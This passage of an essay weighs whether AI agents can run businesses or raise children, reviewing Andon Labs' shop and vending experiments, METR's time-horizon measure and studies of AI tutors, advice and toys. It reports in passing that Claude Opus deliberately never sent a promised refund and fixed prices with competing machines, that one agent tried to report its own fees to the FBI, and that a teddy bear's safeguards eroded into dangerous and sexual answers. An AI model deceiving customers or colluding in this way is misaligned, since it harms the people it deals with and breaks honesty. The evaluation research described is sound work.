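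Huang also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. So he was claiming that an AI could have a brief success, not that it could run a lasting company, and *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI* (Buntz, 2026) calls his working definition of AGI modest. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) notes that few AI researchers accept the standard, partly because a successful business might not need the whole range of human abilities. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI even more commercially, as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The companies have since replaced the AGI terms with fixed dates, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (Huxiu, 2026).

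### A simulated vending machine

Researchers can run a simulated business as often as they like, which gets around the shortage of trials. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. Each model had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. A run ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each step was easy, so the test mainly measured whether a model could stay coherent over a long period.

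Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task reached $844. But in its worst run Claude finished with $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically an agent assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, then failed to recover. One Claude agent decided to close the business, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. These breakdowns did not clearly coincide with the model's memory filling up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

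Andon Labs later released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus also promised a customer a refund and deliberately never sent it, and in a multiplayer version it agreed on prices with competing machines. A score based only on the final balance rewards such behaviour, which is presumably one reason Suleyman added the word "legally".

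### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real goods in Project Vend. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

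Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and employees talked it into giving discounts even though nearly all its customers were employees. It started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

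That was typical of Andon Labs' agents at the time. The company concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves. They handled small tasks well, but put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none had made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in.

Andon Labs then made Claudius report to a second AI, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, Claudius gave away less and the shop eventually became profitable, though perhaps only because employees got tired of asking for deals. Petersson told Fortune (June 2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

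Nobody tested that by letting a person run the same shop. Its customers were also unusually favourable, because they worked in the building and knew they were part of an experiment. But reporters at the Wall Street Journal manipulated a similar machine into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a physical shop. The founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent powered by Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, an essay in Luna's voice from day 13, mentions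 growing revenue, goods on consignment from local artists and a new book club.

Visitors were less impressed. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and too many candles. An SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September found no other customers. He had to order a soda from Luna by telephone even though a clerk was standing there, and Luna misinterpreted the order as a request for a lollipop.

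Reports of Luna's losses differ. Huxiu reported that Luna lost $62,000 in four months, fell behind on the rent and approved time off too readily. A few days later SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reported that the $100,000 had fallen by only $40,000, to $60,000. Both could be right, because unpaid rent counts as a loss before the money leaves the account. In either case, sales fell far short of what the shop spent on running the model.

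Luna ran the shop with human employees, who served customers and did all the physical work. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Even so, he called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off, which may be the same generosity that Huxiu counts as a fault.

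In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Someone had to remind it of the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. The decision was easy to defend, though a competent manager would probably have dealt with the lateness much sooner. Few managers, however, would dismiss anyone without asking a colleague to check the case.

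### Fifteen new businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, and newer results show that it has been no more profitable. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

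The closest experiment to Suleyman's test ended in early December. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and launched five real online businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a payment system, a browser and email. People were not allowed to help. The agents couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

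All fifteen businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first by spending little, but an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have ranked higher. Claude found nearly all the customers. One of its businesses, a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503, the largest loss. Claude's approach might well have done better than Astra's over a few months, but a ranking by profit after 77 hours can't show that.

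Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, so the experiment is weak evidence that the models can't run a business. It is better evidence of what they can do without help, because they set up real businesses that could take payments, and some strangers paid. The agents acted more independently than Suleyman proposed, since he left the approvals and the bank account to people. However, Andon Labs supplied the accounts in advance, and Astra refused to accept some websites' terms of service, which someone with legal standing normally does.

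The shops are partial evidence against the complaint about purpose-built solutions. Andon Labs built a harness for running businesses, but the models were general, and the agents chose the stock, the staff and the business ideas themselves. On the achievement reading, an AI has run a business with people's help. It has not yet shown that it can keep one going in an open market.

### How far current measurement reaches

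The research organisation METR measures how long a task an AI can handle. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on tasks that were mostly software work and had AI agents try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

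In these terms, Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra 12 hours at 50% reliability, but only 70 minutes at 80%. METR fits a curve that can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Astra's two figures imply that $k$ is about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher reliability, Astra would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 19 seconds. The curve is a poor guide so far from the two known points, but it illustrates how expensive reliability is.

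A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, 167 times as long as Astra's 50% horizon. If the horizon doubled every seven months, models would need a little over four years to reach 2,000 hours at a 50% success rate and more than six years at 80%, though progress has often been faster. A childhood lasts about 158,000 hours, counting nights, which is 13,000 times the horizon, and raising a child would require a success rate far above 50%.

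Luna nevertheless ran for months. Running a shop consists of thousands of short tasks, and the shop can survive a mistake such as a bad order of candles. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and end in success or failure, so the horizon doesn't limit how long an agent can keep working or predict how well it will run a business. To extend the method to year-long tasks, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend a year on each one and find an agreed way to score the result.

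### What machines already do for children

Raising a child involves several jobs, and the evidence on how well AI does them is very uneven. Giving advice is the easiest to study. In *The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT*, Leslie-Miller and colleagues (2024) showed 116 parents information about children's health, some written by experts and some by ChatGPT. The parents could hardly tell which was which, and where their ratings differed, they tended to trust ChatGPT more.

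Parents' trust in AI advice doesn't show that the advice is accurate. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Large Language Model in Pediatric Case Studies* (Barile et al., 2024), ChatGPT got the diagnosis wrong in 83 of 100 difficult published cases. Current models would do much better, and most questions from parents are easier than those cases. But someone still has to notice that the child is unwell and decide what to ask. The most useful study would follow children whose parents did and didn't use AI advice and compare how they fared.

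The evidence on tutoring is better because schools can run randomised trials. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students with no AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints prepared by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and mostly avoided the harm, but didn't improve exam results. Many students had apparently used the ordinary chatbot to get answers instead of learning, which a good parent would notice and stop.

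AI can also help a human tutor. In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils in which AI suggested what tutors could say next during lessons, and the tutors decided what to say. Pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were four percentage points more likely to master a topic.

For young children, tutoring is hard to separate from play. In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story with either an adult or a talking device. Questions during the story improved the children's understanding, and the device's questions worked about as well as the adult's. The researchers had prepared the questions in advance, so the device was built only to read in one short activity.

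Open-ended toys have done worse. When the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a teddy bear called Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics at length. Its safeguards weakened as conversations went on, which is worrying because a child might talk to it all afternoon. The maker suspended sales after the report.

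Emotional mistakes are less dramatic but more relevant to raising a child. In *AI in the Early Years* (2026), Goodacre and Gibson of the University of Cambridge watched a small group of young children play with a talking soft toy. When one child said they were sad, the toy answered that it was a happy little bot and suggested carrying on with the fun. Both studies tested commercial products, which are the systems children actually use, so neither shows what the best current models could do with careful design.

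Supervising a child requires more than conversation, because someone has to act if the child climbs onto a windowsill. Home monitors can only raise an alarm, and some have failed to do that. In *Accuracy of Pulse Oximetry-Based Home Baby Monitors*, Bonafide and colleagues (2018) tested two oxygen monitors for babies. One detected most episodes of low oxygen and the other detected none. A modern camera system could detect far more than these simple sensors, but a parent would still have to be within reach.

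Parental responsibility is the part of raising a child that no AI has ever had. An AI can advise a parent on choosing a school or consenting to an operation, but the parent makes the decision and is legally responsible for it.

### The argument about robot nannies

In *The crying shame of robot nannies*, Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey (2010) examined what might happen if machines took over more childcare. They worried about privacy, because a robot that watches a child all day may record everything the child does. They also worried about when a robot should be allowed to restrain a child. Most people would want it to stop a toddler from running into traffic, but someone has to decide whether it may also stop a child from climbing a tree.

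Robots may also deceive children into thinking that the robots care about them. Unlike the dolls children talk to, a robot can answer, remember yesterday's quarrel and sound disappointed when the child leaves. If a robot injures a child, the manufacturer, the programmer and the absent parent could each blame the others.

The Sharkeys' most serious objection is about attachment, the bond through which a young child learns to rely on a particular carer. They used research on neglected children to argue that a child raised almost entirely by robots could suffer lasting emotional and social harm.

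Two replies appeared alongside the paper. In *Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that the likely harm was much smaller than the Sharkeys feared. In *Time will tell*, Belpaeme and Morse argued that it was too early to worry, given how little robots could do. Robots have since become much better at conversation, which weakens that second argument, but they still can't reliably bathe a baby.

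One could also reply that a machine doesn't get drunk or lose its temper. American authorities confirm abuse or neglect of more than half a million children a year, so an ideal parent isn't always the right comparison. Children also form bonds with several people, and a few hours a week with a machine needn't displace any of them. These replies are a good defence of robot babysitters, but they don't help a machine that has to pass the four-task test. Raising a child means being the one the child mainly depends on, and the Sharkeys' objection is strongest when a machine has that role.

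### Why nobody can run the whole trial

An experiment that compares carers is ethical only if researchers are unsure which group of children will do better, and no one doubts that children would do better with a loving family than with a machine. The child also can't consent, and if things go wrong at the age of six, stopping the trial won't undo the harm.

*Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues, 2007) reports a randomised trial of who raises children. The researchers studied 136 young children living in institutions in Romania. They assigned half at random to foster families, which they had to recruit because there were so few, and left the other half in ordinary care. At four and a half, the fostered group had an average IQ of 81, against 73 for the others. The trial was defensible because the researchers offered something they expected to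 be better and left nobody worse off than before.

The Romanian trial found that children from bad institutions did better with a human family. Researchers who wanted to place such children with machines would have to withhold that alternative, or show that nobody could provide it.

Even a test of basic safety would be huge. If a machine causes no serious accident in $n$ hours of care, then with 95% confidence its accident rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 hours, which still allows an average of more than one serious accident per childhood, would take about 300,000 hours without a serious accident. Researchers could collect those hours from many children in short sessions with a parent in the next room. Those sessions would give some evidence about accidents but very little about attachment, or about whether the machine could judge when to let a teenager make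 their own mistakes.

Google DeepMind's proposal to accept demonstrations without deployment doesn't avoid this problem, but smaller tests could measure much of the judgement involved. An AI could read a family's diary over several months and say what it would have done at each point, and experienced parents could compare its answers with other people's. The AI would also have to pick out the entries that mattered, such as three weeks of uneaten lunches.

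### Intelligence, a body or a bond

A machine could do well on such a test and still be unable to raise a child, perhaps because it has no arms to lift one. That obstacle seems incidental, since parents with severe physical disabilities raise children with other people's help. But if an AI gave the instructions and a nanny carried them out, the nanny could say what the clerk said about Luna's shop, and with more reason, because the child would turn to the nanny at night.

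The law is another obstacle, but legal responsibility for a child doesn't always have to rest with an individual person. In England, a court can give parental responsibility to a local authority, which has no body and isn't expected to feel love. Social workers and foster carers act for it. A country could in principle give a machine the same status, but changing the law would not make the machine more intelligent.

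The relationship between parent and child is harder to set aside. A stranger who understands children better than a boy's father does isn't necessarily a better father to him, because the boy also needs this particular man to care about him and stay. Whether a machine could care about a child depends on its inner life, which no test of competence measures. Nobody knows whether a child would do well with a machine that only behaved as if it cared. A machine could therefore fail at raising a child solely because it can't form such a bond, and that isn't clearly a failure of intelligence.

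| System | Built for | Human set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Vending-Bench | General use, in a business harness | Researchers simulated the market | Average of $2,218 from $500, with some collapses |
| Claudius in Project Vend | General use, in a shop harness | Staff restocked and supplied goods | Lost about a fifth of its money in a month, profitable later |
| Luna in San Francisco | General use, in a shop harness | Founders signed the lease; employees served customers; people reviewed and carried out a dismissal | Reported losses of $40,000 to $62,000 in four to five months |
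| Mona in Stockholm | Running a café | Staff did the physical work | Fewer than ten sales on most days, no profit |
| Three models in Make Me a Million-Bench | General use, in a business harness | Andon Labs supplied accounts and $1,000 per business | All 15 businesses lost money in 77 hours |
| ChatGPT as a source of child-health information | General use | Parents judged the text | Parents trusted it at least as much as experts |
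| GPT-4 with teachers' hints | Mathematics practice | Teachers taught the lessons and prepared hints | Better practice scores, no gain in the exam |
| Talking story reader | Asking children about a story | Researchers prepared the questions | Helped understanding about as much as an adult did |
| Kumma | Children's play | Adults tested it | Gave dangerous and sexual answers |
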